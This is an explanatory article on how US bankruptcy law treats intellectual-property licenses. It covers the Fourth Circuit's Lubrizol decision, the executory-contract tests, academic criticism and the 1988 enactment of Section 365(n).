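# Lubrizol and Section 365(n): How Intellectual-Property Licenses Survive the Licensor's Bankruptcy

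## Licenses, bankruptcy and the power to reject a contract

Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep using technology it has licensed after the technology's owner goes bankrupt and rejects the license. Congress added it in 1988. In *Lubrizol Enterprises, Inc. v. Richmond Metal Finishers, Inc.* (1985), the Fourth Circuit had held that a bankrupt owner could end a licensee's right to its technology by rejecting the contract, which alarmed companies that had built products on other people's patents. Section 365(n) covers most intellectual property, but not trademarks. It predates by decades the licensing of AI model weights, the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves.

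Section 365(n) is an exception to the older, much broader power of every bankrupt business to reject almost any kind of unfinished contract.

### What a licensee holds

A license is permission to use something that someone else owns. The owner, or licensor, keeps title to the invention or program and lets the licensee use it, usually in return for payments called royalties. Jeweler and Weimer (1988) distinguish a license from an outright sale on this ground in *Accepting or Rejecting an Executory Contract Governing Intellectual Property in Bankruptcy*, a briefing for Congress. An exclusive license adds a promise that nobody else will get the same rights, while a nonexclusive license leaves the licensor free to grant them to others.

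Four kinds of intellectual property matter here. A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited term, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Copyright gives the author of an original work, such as a book or computer program, control over copying it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A trademark is a name, logo or label that buyers use to identify whose goods they are looking at.

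A licensee's whole business can depend on such a permission. *Bankruptcy and Intellectual Property Amendments* (1988), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the legislation, gives the example of a computer manufacturer whose machines use microchip technology licensed from another company. The manufacturer could protect itself by buying the technology outright, but that is often too expensive, and the owner may refuse to sell because it would lose control of its invention. A sale would also leave a single company with technology that many licensees could have shared.

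### What happens when the licensor files

Federal law governs bankruptcy in the United States, and since 1978 the statute has been the Bankruptcy Code, Title 11 of the U.S. Code. A company that cannot pay its debts has two main options under the Code, and lawyers call each by its chapter number.

Under Chapter 7 the business closes. A trustee takes over the company's assets, converts them to cash and distributes the money to creditors. An individual usually receives a discharge, which is a release from the remaining debts, but a company does not, according to the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 7*. A company has little use for a discharge because it will not trade again.

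Under Chapter 11 the company keeps operating while it works out a plan to pay its creditors some of what it owes. Creditors who would not be paid in full vote on the plan, and a judge decides whether to confirm it. According to the U.S. Courts' guide *Chapter 11*, courts order the appointment of an outside trustee in only a small number of cases, for reasons such as fraud or gross mismanagement. Otherwise the company runs its own bankruptcy as a "debtor in possession", with nearly all of a trustee's powers and a duty to use them for the creditors' benefit. The word "trustee" therefore covers both arrangements, and in Chapter 11 the managers who signed a license may be the same people who later decide whether to break it.

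The filing creates the estate, which consists of all the debtor's property and rights. In *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, a chapter of a textbook on licensing, Contreras (2022) includes patents, copyrights and the debtor's own license rights in the estate. He cites an Illinois case in which the court counted a pending patent application as estate property, along with the royalties the patent would earn once it issued. For a technology company, then, the intellectual property it has licensed out may well be the most valuable asset available to its creditors.

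Filing also triggers the automatic stay, a freeze on lawsuits, collection and seizure of the debtor's property. Creditors with collateral have a claim on particular assets, and unsecured creditors share anything that remains. The U.S. Courts' *Process* notes that there is little or nothing to sell in most Chapter 7 cases, though these include cases filed by many individuals.

### Assume or reject

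In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019), Justice Elena Kagan described a contract that neither side has finished performing as both an asset and a liability of the bankruptcy estate. The debtor has a right to what the other side still owes and a duty to perform its own obligations in return. Section 365(a) of the Code lets the trustee, with the court's approval, decide whether the asset outweighs the liability.

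If the contract is a good deal, the trustee can assume it, which means taking it on in full. The trustee must then cure most existing defaults or give adequate assurance of a prompt cure. The trustee must also compensate the other party for its losses from those defaults and give adequate assurance of future performance. If the contract is a bad deal, the trustee can reject it and stop performing.

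A "bad" contract here includes one that is merely worse than the alternative. The House Judiciary Committee observed that a trustee will sometimes reject a contract because a new one with someone else would bring in more money. This is the usual danger for a licensee. Honoring a license may cost the licensor very little, but the technology can be worth more to a buyer or a new licensee if the old licensee no longer has rights to it.

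In Chapter 7 the trustee has 60 days to decide whether to keep or reject the contract, unless the court extends the deadline. If the trustee does nothing, the contract counts as rejected. In Chapter 11 the trustee may wait until the court confirms a plan, which can take a long time, although the other party may ask the judge to set an earlier date. A licensee that doesn't want to wait will find it hard to leave, because Section 365(e) generally makes unenforceable any clause that would end the contract because of the bankruptcy. In a case that Contreras recounts, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a customer had violated the automatic stay when it terminated its contract with a bankrupt supplier without the bankruptcy court's permission.

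### Which contracts are executory

The power in Section 365(a) extends only to leases and to contracts that are "executory", a word the Code never defines. Congress roughly described these as contracts on which both sides still owe some performance. Many courts use a stricter test, which the Harvard law professor Vern Countryman set out in *Executory Contracts in Bankruptcy* (1973). A contract is executory under this test if each side still has so much left to do that stopping would be a material breach, meaning one serious enough to excuse the other side from performing.

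A license is not executory if the licensee paid a lump sum on signing and owes nothing more, because the licensee has no remaining duty to breach. A duty to keep making fixed payments does not change the result, since courts treat a bare promise to pay money as a debt. Most working licenses require more of the licensee. The Fourth Circuit found that a promise to deliver quarterly sales reports and keep books open to inspection was enough. A licensor's duty can count even if it may never fall due, such as a promise to defend the licensee against infringement suits. A promise not to do something can also count. In 1980, the Ninth Circuit held that a software owner's promise not to sell to anyone but its exclusive licensee made the contract executory. An ordinary license with running royalties will therefore usually be executory, but a fully paid one may not be.

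Scholars have been unhappy with the Countryman test for decades. *A New Approach to Executory Contracts*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, gives the example of an option to buy land at a favorable price. The holder has no obligation to buy and so nothing to breach, which means that under the test a bankrupt holder cannot assume what may be its best asset. Parties also exploit the test's vagueness, arguing that a contract is executory or not depending on what suits them in each case. Jay Westbrook, a bankruptcy scholar, proposed dropping the requirement that a contract be executory and asking only whether assumption or rejection would benefit the estate. An expert group advising the American Bankruptcy Institute's commission on Chapter 11 reform also recommended this, but the commission refused and urged Congress to write the Countryman test into the Code.

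### How closely courts look

Court approval gives the licensee little protection. Courts review the choice to reject under the business-judgment rule. They borrowed the rule from corporate law, where it stops judges from overruling company directors just because they would have decided differently. The Fourth Circuit held that a decision to reject stands unless it is so unreasonable that it could rest only on "bad faith, or whim or caprice". The trustee has to show a plausible gain for the estate, and the court does not consider the other party's losses.

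The House Judiciary Committee described a line of cases, beginning with *In re Huang* in 1982, in which courts claimed the power to refuse a rejection if the harm to the other party would be disproportionate to the benefit to creditors. In one of them, *In re Petur*, a bankruptcy court in Washington State would not let a licensor reject a license because the licensee would have gone out of business. But this is the minority view, and a licensee would be unwise to rely on it. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports a more typical outcome from St. Louis, where a bauxite producer wanted to reject a money-losing supply contract. Its customer, an aluminum maker that was also in Chapter 11, told the judge that rejection would close the company and eliminate more than 2,000 jobs. The judge declined to weigh that harm and applied the usual rule.

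### Ten cents on the dollar

Under Section 365(g), rejection "constitutes a breach" of the contract. The other party can claim damages but cannot compel the debtor to perform. The claim is also worth much less than it would be against a solvent company, because the Code treats the breach as occurring immediately before the bankruptcy filing, even if the trustee rejects the contract a year later. The damages therefore become an unsecured debt from before the filing. If the trustee had assumed the contract first and then broken it, the breach would carry the later date, and Jeweler and Weimer note that liabilities under an assumed contract rank high among the estate's expenses.

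Suppose a computer maker builds its only product around a chip design that it licenses, and the licensor files under Chapter 11. A competitor offers $3 million more for the design than the existing license would bring in, provided the computer maker loses access. The trustee rejects the license, and the court sets the computer maker's damages at $10 million.

Other unsecured creditors hold claims of $190 million, so unsecured claims now total $200 million. After secured creditors and the costs of the case are paid, $20 million is left to share, including the competitor's $3 million. Unsecured creditors therefore receive 10 cents on the dollar, which gives the computer maker $1 million for its $10 million loss.

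The other creditors gain $2 million from the rejection, because they divide $19 million among themselves instead of $17 million. The decision leaves the licensee $9 million short, but under the business-judgment rule the trustee has done nothing wrong. A judge who followed *Huang* might well refuse to approve the rejection.

The $9 million understates the computer maker's loss. If rejection has ended the license, the company can no longer lawfully sell its computer, and it can't use the $1 million to buy a new chip design in the meantime because the money arrives only at the end of the case. The House Judiciary Committee noted that in some fields no adequate substitute may exist at any price. A licensee may also recover less than ten cents on the dollar. Tempnology, the sportswear company whose bankruptcy led to the 2019 Supreme Court case, told the justices that its estate had already paid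 out everything it had, so its licensee could win damages but collect nothing.

### What a breach undoes

The computer maker's worst loss, the loss of the design itself, occurs only if rejection ends the license. Under Section 365(g), rejection is a "breach," but the section has no express rule about rights that a licensor granted before it went bankrupt.

The U.S. Supreme Court used a leased photocopier to illustrate the problem. A dealer leases the copier to a law firm and promises to service it every month, but then stops coming. Outside bankruptcy, the firm can either return the copier and sue, or keep it, continue paying and sue over the missed service. The dealer cannot demand the copier back because of its own breach. If the dealer is bankrupt and rejects the lease, everyone agrees that the servicing stops and that the firm has a claim for damages. The dispute is over who gets the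 copier. On one view, rejection works like any other breach, so the firm keeps it; on the other, rejection works more like rescission, the unwinding of a contract, so the copier goes back to the estate.

A license is a harder case than the copier because there may be no physical object to keep. Contreras attributes the difficulty to the fact that the grant, the most important event under a license, happens on the day of signing, yet most licenses also bind both sides to years of further duties. Viewed as a completed grant, a license is something the licensor cannot take back by defaulting, just as the dealer cannot take back the copier. But a license can also be viewed as a promise that the licensor is still keeping, and that a bankrupt company may stop keeping. The question is whether a debtor's breach only stops its own future performance or also takes back rights it has already granted.

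## The Lubrizol decision of 1985

In *Lubrizol*, the Fourth Circuit held that when a bankrupt licensor rejects a license, the licensee loses the rights it was granted. The license covered a metal-coating process that the licensee had never used.

### A license in place of a debt

Richmond Metal Finishers, a Virginia company, granted Lubrizol Enterprises a nonexclusive license to the process on July 8, 1982. *Rejection of Intellectual Property License Agreements* (2010) describes the technology as unpatented, so Richmond had to rely on secrecy to protect it. Under the license, Lubrizol forgave part of the debt Richmond already owed it, deferred collecting another part and took the rest as a credit against future royalties.

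The Fourth Circuit's opinion, which the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judicial Panel* (2018) reprints in full, sets out each side's duties. Richmond had to tell Lubrizol about any patent-infringement suit over the process and defend against it. It also had to tell Lubrizol about any other use or licensing of the process, and under a most-favored-licensee clause it had to reduce Lubrizol's royalty rate if a later licensee got a lower one. Richmond also had to cover Lubrizol's losses from any misrepresentation or broken warranty. Lubrizol, besides canceling debt, had to account for and pay royalties and keep the technology confidential for a number of years.

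Lubrizol had agreed not to use the process until May 1, 1983. When Richmond filed under Chapter 11 on August 16, 1983, neither company had defaulted. The process was Richmond's principal asset and its best hope of raising money. Richmond wanted to sell it, or license it on better terms, unhindered by Lubrizol's license, so it asked the bankruptcy court for permission to reject that license.

### Two judges in Virginia

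In a 1983 memorandum opinion, the bankruptcy judge, Blackwell Shelley, granted Richmond's request to reject the contract. He found that the contract was executory and that rejecting it would benefit Richmond. Richmond's president had testified that interested buyers backed off when he told them about Lubrizol, because "it was not clear title to the technology". Lubrizol did not rebut this testimony. Shelley also noted that Lubrizol had not shown that it had paid any royalties or ever would. He later refused to suspend his order while Lubrizol appealed.

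District Judge D. Dortch Warriner reversed the bankruptcy judge in April 1984. Richmond had missed the deadline for its brief, so Warriner had only Lubrizol's written argument. His opinion, *In re Richmond Metal Finishers, Inc.* (1984), compared the license to a sale of land in which the seller lends the buyer the price. The buyer already has the land and pays for it over time, while the seller still has a duty to defend the buyer's title. Countryman himself had written that such a sale is not executory. Warriner thought Richmond was in much the same position because it had handed over the technology and had little left to do except collect royalties and defend Lubrizol's right to use it.

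Countryman had also written that all unexpired patent licenses should count as executory, which weighed against this argument. Warriner answered that Countryman's cases all involved bankrupt licensees, whereas here the licensor was bankrupt. He held only that whether a license is executory depends on its facts.

Warriner then assumed that rejection could not affect Lubrizol's right to use the process. He found it hard to imagine that a bankruptcy court could strip a company of intellectual property it had bought. If Lubrizol kept that right, rejection would free Richmond only from its duty to defend Lubrizol's rights, and Lubrizol had already offered in its brief to waive everything Richmond owed it. Warriner had little patience with the president's testimony. The license was nonexclusive, so a buyer could use the process freely alongside Lubrizol, and the president had never shown the agreement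 itself to potential buyers. In a footnote, Warriner added that a bankrupt company might well profit from taking back an asset it had sold and reselling it at a better price, but that the law would not allow it.

Warriner wrote that Richmond had no obligation to refrain from licensing the process to others, but he left a gap by not discussing the most-favored-licensee clause. The clause allowed other licenses but made a low-priced one costly to Richmond, which would have had to give Lubrizol the same rate.

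### Executory on both sides

The Fourth Circuit reversed Warriner on March 15, 1985. Judge James Dickson Phillips, writing for a three-judge panel, started with the clause that Warriner had passed over. It restricted the rates Richmond could set for other licensees for as long as the license lasted, so Phillips treated it as a continuing promise of restraint. He also counted Richmond's duties to defend lawsuits and cover losses, even though they might never fall due.

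Lubrizol's duties were harder to fit within Countryman's test, because a duty to pay money was not enough on its own. Phillips relied on Lubrizol's duties to provide sales reports, keep its account books open, and maintain confidentiality. Under the test, a failure to perform has to be serious enough to excuse the other side. The Fourth Circuit made that finding about Richmond's duties but did not explain why a missing sales report would be so serious, especially from a licensee with no sales. Confidentiality would have been a better ground, because a licensee that leaked an unpatented process could destroy most of the process's value.

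The court also did not mention Lubrizol's offer to waive Richmond's duties. If the waiver was effective, Richmond arguably had nothing left to perform, so the contract was not executory.

That offer makes sense only because of an oddity in the test. Lubrizol had bargained for notice, a matching royalty rate and a legal defense, and those promises exposed its license to rejection. A licensee that had negotiated badly and got no promises might have kept its license. In *A Functional Analysis of Executory Contracts*, Westbrook (1989) used this oddity to argue against the whole decision, finding no policy in contract or bankruptcy law to support the distinction. In Credit Slips' *Dysfunctional Analysis Part 1* (2015), he was still arguing that harm to the other party should never depend on whether a contract is executory.

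Even a licensee with no remaining obligations may be at risk. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Risk of an Offensive Use of Catapult* describes a Ninth Circuit case, *In re CFLC*, in which a company had paid once for a nonexclusive patent license and owed no further royalties. The court held that the patent owner still owed significant performance because it had to keep refraining from suing the licensee. By that reasoning, the licensor under almost any nonexclusive patent license has unfinished obligations until the patent expires.

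### Deference to the debtor

The court then applied the business-judgment rule to the question of whether rejection would benefit Richmond. Richmond's president had testified that the process would be easier to sell or license without Lubrizol, and nobody had contradicted him. Phillips held that Warriner had replaced the debtor's judgment with his own. Later courts have kept this part of the decision. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual* quotes the same test, including its exception for bad faith or "whim, or caprice," from an Alabama case decided ten years after *Lubrizol*.

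The evidence was thin, consisting of one witness's account of how buyers who had not read the license reacted. But the rule requires very little, and the account was believable because a company that wants exclusive use of a process will pay more if no one else has a license to it.

This account depends on Lubrizol losing the right to use the process. If Lubrizol keeps that right, rejection only frees Richmond from the most-favored-licensee clause and its other continuing duties. That might have been worth something, and Warriner was probably too quick to dismiss it, but the buyers had not complained about those duties. Most of the business case for rejection therefore depended on a legal question, the meaning of "breach" in Section 365(g).

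### Money and nothing else

Phillips held that a licensee whose license is rejected can claim only damages. Lubrizol could not seek specific performance, a court order that makes a party do what it promised, even if an ordinary court would have granted it. It also could not rely on any clause in the license that let it keep using the process after Richmond breached. The court reached this result because it read the legislative history to mean that Congress intended Section 365(g) to provide only a damages remedy, and because it thought specific performance would defeat the purpose of rejection.

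For the legislative history, the court cited a single page of the House report on the Bankruptcy Code, without quoting it. The second reason is partly right, because a debtor that still has to perform has not escaped its contract. But Lubrizol could use the process without any performance by Richmond, as long as Richmond did not interfere. The court did not explain why the rule that nobody can force a debtor to keep its promises means that a licensee must stop using what it already has.

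The court also had before it a precedent that supported the opposite conclusion. Phillips cited the Ninth Circuit's *In re Select-A-Seat Corporation* (1980) to show that a promise not to do something can make a contract executory. Select-A-Seat made software for selling tickets to sports and entertainment events. In November 1976 it gave Fenix Cattle Company exclusive rights to the software in most of the world, in return for $140,000 and five percent of Fenix's annual net income from the software. Select-A-Seat's president also controlled Fenix, and creditors forced Select-A-Seat into bankruptcy 23 days after the deal.

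The Ninth Circuit let the trustee reject the contract, but Fenix lost only its exclusivity and its warranties. Fenix could still use and sell the software that Select-A-Seat had delivered. The judges compared the rejected promises to a landlord's duty to supply heat or electricity, which rejection can cancel without ending the lease. Under this approach, Richmond's rejection would have ended its promises of a matching royalty rate and a legal defense, but Lubrizol could have kept using the process.

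The Fourth Circuit did not mention that part of the ruling. It was not bound by *Select-A-Seat* and could have distinguished it on at least two grounds. The trustee in that case had not tried to revoke the license, so the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether a trustee could. The case also arose under the old Bankruptcy Act, which Congress replaced in 1978. Still, the Fourth Circuit relied on *Select-A-Seat* for the first half of its analysis, so it should have explained why it left out this part of the ruling.

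### Breach without cancellation

Michael Andrew and Jay Westbrook built the main academic case against the decision. Westbrook starts from the idea that a bankruptcy estate has the same rights under the debtor's contracts as any other party would, with three exceptions. The estate pays damages at a fraction of their face value, no court can order it to perform a purely contractual promise, and it can use the avoiding powers, which let a trustee undo certain transfers made before the bankruptcy.

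Neither of the first two exceptions lets an estate revoke a license. A solvent licensor that breaks its promise to defend a licensee against lawsuits is like the copier dealer. The license stays in force, and the licensee still owes royalties but can deduct its damages from them. Westbrook relied here on patent license law, which applies to an unpatented process only by analogy, but it would be strange if a licensor could profit from its own breach only when the process was unpatented.

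Andrew, in *Executory Contracts in Bankruptcy: Understanding "Rejection"* (1988), reached a similar result by another route. He saw rejection as only the estate's decision not to take on the debtor's contract, which keeps the contract's burdens off the estate but does not undo what the debtor did before bankruptcy. Westbrook reports that Andrew thought it unfortunate that the Code calls rejection a "breach". Andrew and Westbrook argued for years, but neither thought that rejection cancels a contract. In 1992 a New York bankruptcy court, in *Cohen v. Drexel Burnham Lambert Group, Inc.*, relied heavily on both and gave up the traditional focus on whether a contract is executory.

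Westbrook did not fault the Fourth Circuit's instincts. Lubrizol was an old creditor that had taken valuable rights in exchange for debt, on terms that looked lopsided, while Richmond's other creditors waited. But he objected that the avoiding powers already address this problem, and that those powers have limits.

One of them covers preferences, which are transfers that pay off an old debt to one creditor shortly before bankruptcy, at the expense of the rest. The trustee can generally reverse a preference if the debtor was insolvent and made the transfer within 90 days of filing. Richmond signed the license more than a year before it filed, but Westbrook suggested that a court might date the transfer from May 1, 1983, when Lubrizol could first use the process. Richmond filed 107 days after that, so the transfer would still fall outside the 90-day period. Before 1978 the period was four months,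 so the license might have been voidable under the earlier law.

The trustee can undo a transfer if the debtor was insolvent at the time and received less than reasonably equivalent value. Lubrizol had never used the process and perhaps never would, so its promise to pay royalties may have been worth very little. Westbrook thought this was another possible ground for attacking the license.

Rejection, as the Fourth Circuit applied it, has no comparable limits. A licensor could take back a license that it had granted at a fair price ten years before bankruptcy, when it was financially healthy. The Code does not even require the licensor to be insolvent to reject the license. Westbrook warned that any patent or trademark owner could now file under Chapter 11 to get out of a license that was valid under contract law. This objection is difficult to answer, because Congress set a 90-day limit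 on preferences to protect older transactions, and the limit offers little protection if a debtor can avoid it by moving to reject.

### The case for the court

The best argument for the Fourth Circuit's decision is that Congress had protected some parties to rejected contracts but not technology licensees. Section 365(h) gave special treatment to tenants whose landlords go bankrupt, and the court found that the law also treated workers under union contracts specially. Phillips accepted that the result put "serious burdens" on companies like Lubrizol and could have a "general chilling effect" on their willingness to deal with businesses in financial difficulty. But he thought that Congress had foreseen such consequences when it allowed rejection, and that judges should not add an exception.

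The argument has force, but it assumes that rejection ends the other party's rights, which the court needed to prove. If rejection does end a tenant's rights, Section 365(h) is an exception that doesn't cover licensees. If rejection only excuses the landlord from future duties, the tenant would have kept the premises anyway, and the section mostly fills in the details. The court further weakened its argument by likening licenses to leases to show that they were executory, then giving the licensee less than a tenant would get. The Supreme Court rejected *Lubrizol*'s reasoning in 2019.

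The court could also have relied on the nature of a nonexclusive license. In *CFLC*, the Ninth Circuit called a nonexclusive patent license "a mere waiver of the right to sue" the licensee for infringement. If so, the licensor has transferred nothing, and a debtor that rejects the contract is free to sue. Westbrook replied that outside bankruptcy, a licensee sued by its licensor would win, and could also get a court order against interference with its sales. Such a right is more than a claim for damages, whatever the law calls it, and Westbrook argued that it should therefore survive in bankruptcy.

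The process was nearly all that Richmond had, and selling it free of Lubrizol's rights would have raised more for Richmond's other creditors. Lubrizol had given up some debt for its license but had not built a business on it, so losing the license may have done it little harm. According to Westbrook, Shelley even suggested that Lubrizol might be unable to prove any damages, because it had never exercised its rights. On these facts, the result is easier to defend than the rule, which applied equally to a manufacturer whose only product depended on its license.

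The Supreme Court declined to hear Lubrizol's appeal in 1986, and two years later Congress wrote the missing exception for licensees.

### Courts that weighed the harm

A few courts had already tried to protect the other party by refusing to allow rejection, which avoided deciding what rejection does to that party's rights. The first case in this line, *In re Huang* (1982), concerned a real estate contract rather than a license, as Glass explains in *In re Chi Feng Huang*. The trial court refused to let the trustee reject the contract because the other party, Robert Pierce, would have lost the increase he expected in the property's value. The trustee appealed to a panel of bankruptcy judges, which hears such appeals in the Ninth Circuit.

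The panel started from a test that offered little to people in Pierce's position. Linna and Van Antwerp (2009), in *Courts' Treatment of Executory Contracts When Both Parties Are Debtors*, quote its view that the "primary issue" is whether rejection would benefit the general unsecured creditors. The exception for disproportionate harm qualified that test.

*In re Petur* applied the idea to a license. The licensor had to supply its Canadian licensee with the product, information, know-how and consulting, and the licensee owed royalties on its sales. The judge, citing *Huang*, agreed that the contract was executory and that the business-judgment test governed, but he refused to approve the rejection, to keep the licensee in business. Not all courts followed him. Westbrook lists *In re Logical Software* (1986), a Massachusetts bankruptcy court ruling on a software license, as in agreement with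 *Lubrizol*.

When courts weigh the harm to the licensee, a company cannot know in advance whether its license is safe, though the approach is appealing when the licensee's survival is at stake. The outcome depends on how badly the licensee would suffer, how much the creditors stand to gain, and whether the judge accepts the test at all. The test probably would not have helped Lubrizol, either. A judge in Virginia who applied *Petur* would have had to weigh the loss of a process that Lubrizol had never used against the main asset of a bankrupt company.

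## The 1988 Act and what it covers

Senators Dennis DeConcini and Howell Heflin introduced a bill to undo *Lubrizol* in August 1987, and Representative Don Edwards introduced one in the House in May 1988. A subcommittee in each chamber held a hearing that June. Most of the witnesses spoke for technology companies. In the House, a lawyer from Apple represented the Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers Association, and a lawyer from General Electric represented a group called Intellectual Property Owners. The president of the computer makers' association testified in the Senate, as did executives of two biotechnology companies, Xoma and Genentech. George Hahn testified at both hearings for the National Bankruptcy Conference, an organization of bankruptcy lawyers, judges and professors. Neither committee listed a witness from a bank or a creditors' group, although creditors stood to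 lose money under the bill.

The bill met little resistance. The Senate committee approved it unanimously, the House committee approved its own version by voice vote, and the Reagan administration supported it. The Senate passed its bill on September 20. In early October the House passed its version, then set that aside and passed the Senate's bill. It became law on October 18, 1988, as *Public Law 100-506* (1988). The Act added a definition of "intellectual property" to the Bankruptcy Code and a new subsection, 365(n), to the section on executory contracts.

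### Owning instead of licensing

Supporters of the bill feared that companies would stop accepting licenses and demand ownership, a concern that recurs throughout the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the Senate bill, *Intellectual Property Bankruptcy Protection Act* (1988). A company that wants to use an invention in one product or one region does not need to own it. After *Lubrizol*, though, the company might lose its license if the licensor went bankrupt, so a cautious company would insist on an assignment, an outright transfer of title. The inventor would then have to either agree and take a license back from the new owner to keep using the invention, or refuse and risk losing the deal.

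The committee was mostly worried about small inventors. Licensing lets an inventor raise money for development, keep a share of the eventual profits, and choose a different partner for each use. A chemist whose coating works on both aircraft parts and surgical tools can license it to one company in each industry. If the aircraft company insists on owning the coating instead of licensing it, the coating's use in surgery depends on a company with no interest in surgery. The committee also expected some companies to accept licenses but pay less for them because of the risk, and it noted the irony that underpaid inventors are more likely to go bankrupt.

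The Commerce Department's general counsel, Robert Brumley, argued in a letter to the committee that careful drafting could not solve the problem. The Fourth Circuit had relied on duties of forbearance, notice, accounting and payment. Brumley wrote that forbearance and payment are the essence of a license, and that many if not most licenses also contain the other two. He therefore considered it "virtually impossible" to write a license that would survive where courts followed *Lubrizol*. He expected investors to ask licensors for proof of financial stability, which independent inventors and small businesses would find hardest to give.

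Brumley's argument is stronger than the prediction about assignments because it follows from the Fourth Circuit's opinion. Neither committee counted the deals that had changed or collapsed in the three years since the decision, and the House Judiciary Committee attributed the claim of a chilling effect to the bill's "proponents". Still, the fear was reasonable, since any company's lawyer could read the opinion and draw the same conclusion. Three decades later, the Federal Bar Association (2019) still gave this fear as a reason for the Act, describing licenses that could "evaporate in the event of bankruptcy".

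The case law was also less uniform than the supporters' argument implied. In June 1987 a federal district court in Massachusetts had overturned the bankruptcy court's ruling in *Logical Software*, which had relied on *Lubrizol*. The district court told the bankruptcy judge to weigh the damage to the licensee's business against the benefit to creditors, as the courts in *Huang* and *Petur* had done. The House committee knew about this decision and still wanted a statute to remove the uncertainty.

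### Tenants as the model

The drafters took their solution from Section 365(h), which protects tenants. If a bankrupt landlord rejects a lease, the tenant can either treat the lease as ended and claim damages, or stay for the rest of the term and any renewal it could have claimed on its own, as long as it pays the rent. The landlord no longer has to heat the building but cannot evict the tenant. Some form of this protection has existed since 1938.

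The Senate committee thought that licensees needed the same choice as tenants because inventions, like buildings, are unique, and a licensee or tenant that loses one cannot simply buy an equivalent. A bankrupt licensor could stop training the licensee's staff or improving the technology, but it could not take the technology back.

A licensee may treat the license as ended if the rejection is serious enough to allow this under the license itself, nonbankruptcy law, or "an agreement made by the licensee with another entity". The drafters followed the lease provision closely and copied the last phrase from it. Jeweler and Weimer could not work out how a licensee's agreement with an outsider would excuse it from its contract with the licensor. They traced the wording to a 1984 amendment on leases and timeshares, but found no explanation there either.

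Section 365(h) protected a tenant only if the term of the lease had begun, and the drafters also deliberately left that condition out of Section 365(n). The Senate committee explained that a license often takes effect only after a later event, such as the issue of a patent or the Food and Drug Administration's approval of a drug, and that it wanted to protect those licensees too. Lubrizol had agreed to wait almost ten months before using Richmond's process. If Richmond had gone bankrupt during that time, a trustee could have used the lease wording to argue that Lubrizol's term had not started.

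The two provisions also differ on payment. A tenant can deduct the cost of the landlord's missing services from its rent, but a licensee that keeps its rights must pay its royalties without any such deduction. Jeweler and Weimer doubted that the comparison with real estate would work in every case, because licenses vary so much and can be so complicated, and they expected the courts to work out where it applied.

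### A mistake or an exception

The two committees agreed on the remedy but disagreed about the law they were changing. The Senate committee thought *Lubrizol* was a mistake and wrote that the recent decisions had imposed a burden on American technology "never intended by Congress". In its view, rejection should free a licensor from its active duties, such as providing updates, but not from its passive duty to let the licensee use the technology. The committee also saw that, under the Fourth Circuit's rule, courts applying the business-judgment test would nearly always approve rejection, because getting valuable rights back nearly always benefits the estate.

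The House committee wrote that courts had treated rejected licenses the same way as other rejected contracts, and it did not fault them for doing so. Over the years Congress had given special treatment to shopping-center leases, timeshares, union contracts and retirees' benefits, and the committee described the bill as "another exception to section 365". Hahn had testified that Congress should rewrite the whole section so that it worked consistently. The committee agreed, adding that further "special interest exceptions" were undesirable, but it still acted because it thought the danger to technology licensing was too serious to wait for a full rewrite.

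A patent licensee has the same protection whether Section 365(n) creates an exception or corrects a mistake. The difference matters to licensees the statute doesn't cover, above all trademark licensees, whom Congress left out pending further study. If Section 365(n) is an exception, the ordinary rule is presumably the opposite, and a trademark licensee loses its rights when the licensor rejects the contract. Lawyers call this reasoning a negative inference. If Section 365(n) corrects a mistake, a licensee's rights ordinarily survive rejection, and a trademark licensee keeps them without a special provision.

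Both committees tried to limit the bill's effect on other contracts. The Senate committee wrote that it did not intend "any inference to be drawn" about contracts unrelated to intellectual property. The House committee wrote that the bill should not apply "either directly or by analogy" to other kinds of contract. The existing section and case law would continue to govern those. The House's wording was less useful to a trademark licensee because the existing case law included *Lubrizol*.

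The disagreement came before the Supreme Court in 2019, when Tempnology argued for the negative inference to end a trademark license. Justice Kagan rejected the argument and quoted the Senate committee's view that the bill corrected a misperception. Justice Sotomayor, in a concurrence, quoted the committee's sentence about inferences. Neither justice mentioned the House report, which supported Tempnology better than anything the Senate committee wrote.

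The House report probably would not have changed the outcome, because Kagan relied mainly on the word "breach" in Section 365(g), which Congress had chosen ten years before either committee wrote. A committee's opinion in 1988 is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. The same applies to the Senate committee's statement, which Kagan quoted, about what Congress had never intended, so the text supports the decision better than that history does.

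### Six kinds of property

The definition, now Section 101(35A) of the United States Bankruptcy Code, consists of six items and a limiting phrase.

The first item is a trade secret. In 1988 no federal statute defined the term, and Jeweler and Weimer found that courts disagreed about it. Many used the definition in the *Restatement of Torts*, a 1939 summary of state law by legal scholars. That definition covered any formula, device or compilation of information, including a customer list, that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., adopted a narrower definition for cases about access to government records. The information had to be useful in making or processing goods and had to result from innovation or substantial effort, so a customer list would not qualify.

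Congress did not choose between them. The Senate committee acknowledged that a federal statute would not normally deal with trade secrets, which were a matter for the states, but thought it appropriate here because bankruptcy can alter rights that state law creates. Lubrizol itself might have needed trade secrets to be covered. *Rejection of Intellectual Property License Agreements* describes Richmond's process as unpatented, in which case it could probably qualify only as a trade secret, although the U.S. Supreme Court later called the license a patent license.

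The second item is an "invention, process, design, or plant protected under title 35", the federal patent statute. The list includes designs because federal law grants patents on the appearance of manufactured objects as well as on how things work. The third item is a patent application. An applicant has few rights against competitors until the patent issues, and the House committee included applications only to the extent that other law protects them. Their inclusion matters to a company that licenses a new technology early, when the inventor may have only applications.

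The fourth item, a plant variety, overlaps with the "plant" in the second. Title 35 provides patents for plants that growers reproduce from cuttings or grafts. The Plant Variety Protection Act provides separate protection, originally for varieties grown from seed.

The fifth is a work of authorship protected under title 17, the copyright statute, which covers computer programs as well as books and films. The last is a mask work, the three-dimensional pattern of layers in a semiconductor chip, for which Congress had created a special form of protection in 1984. The computer manufacturer in the House committee's example, whose machines depended on another company's chip technology, might rely on this category along with patents and trade secrets.

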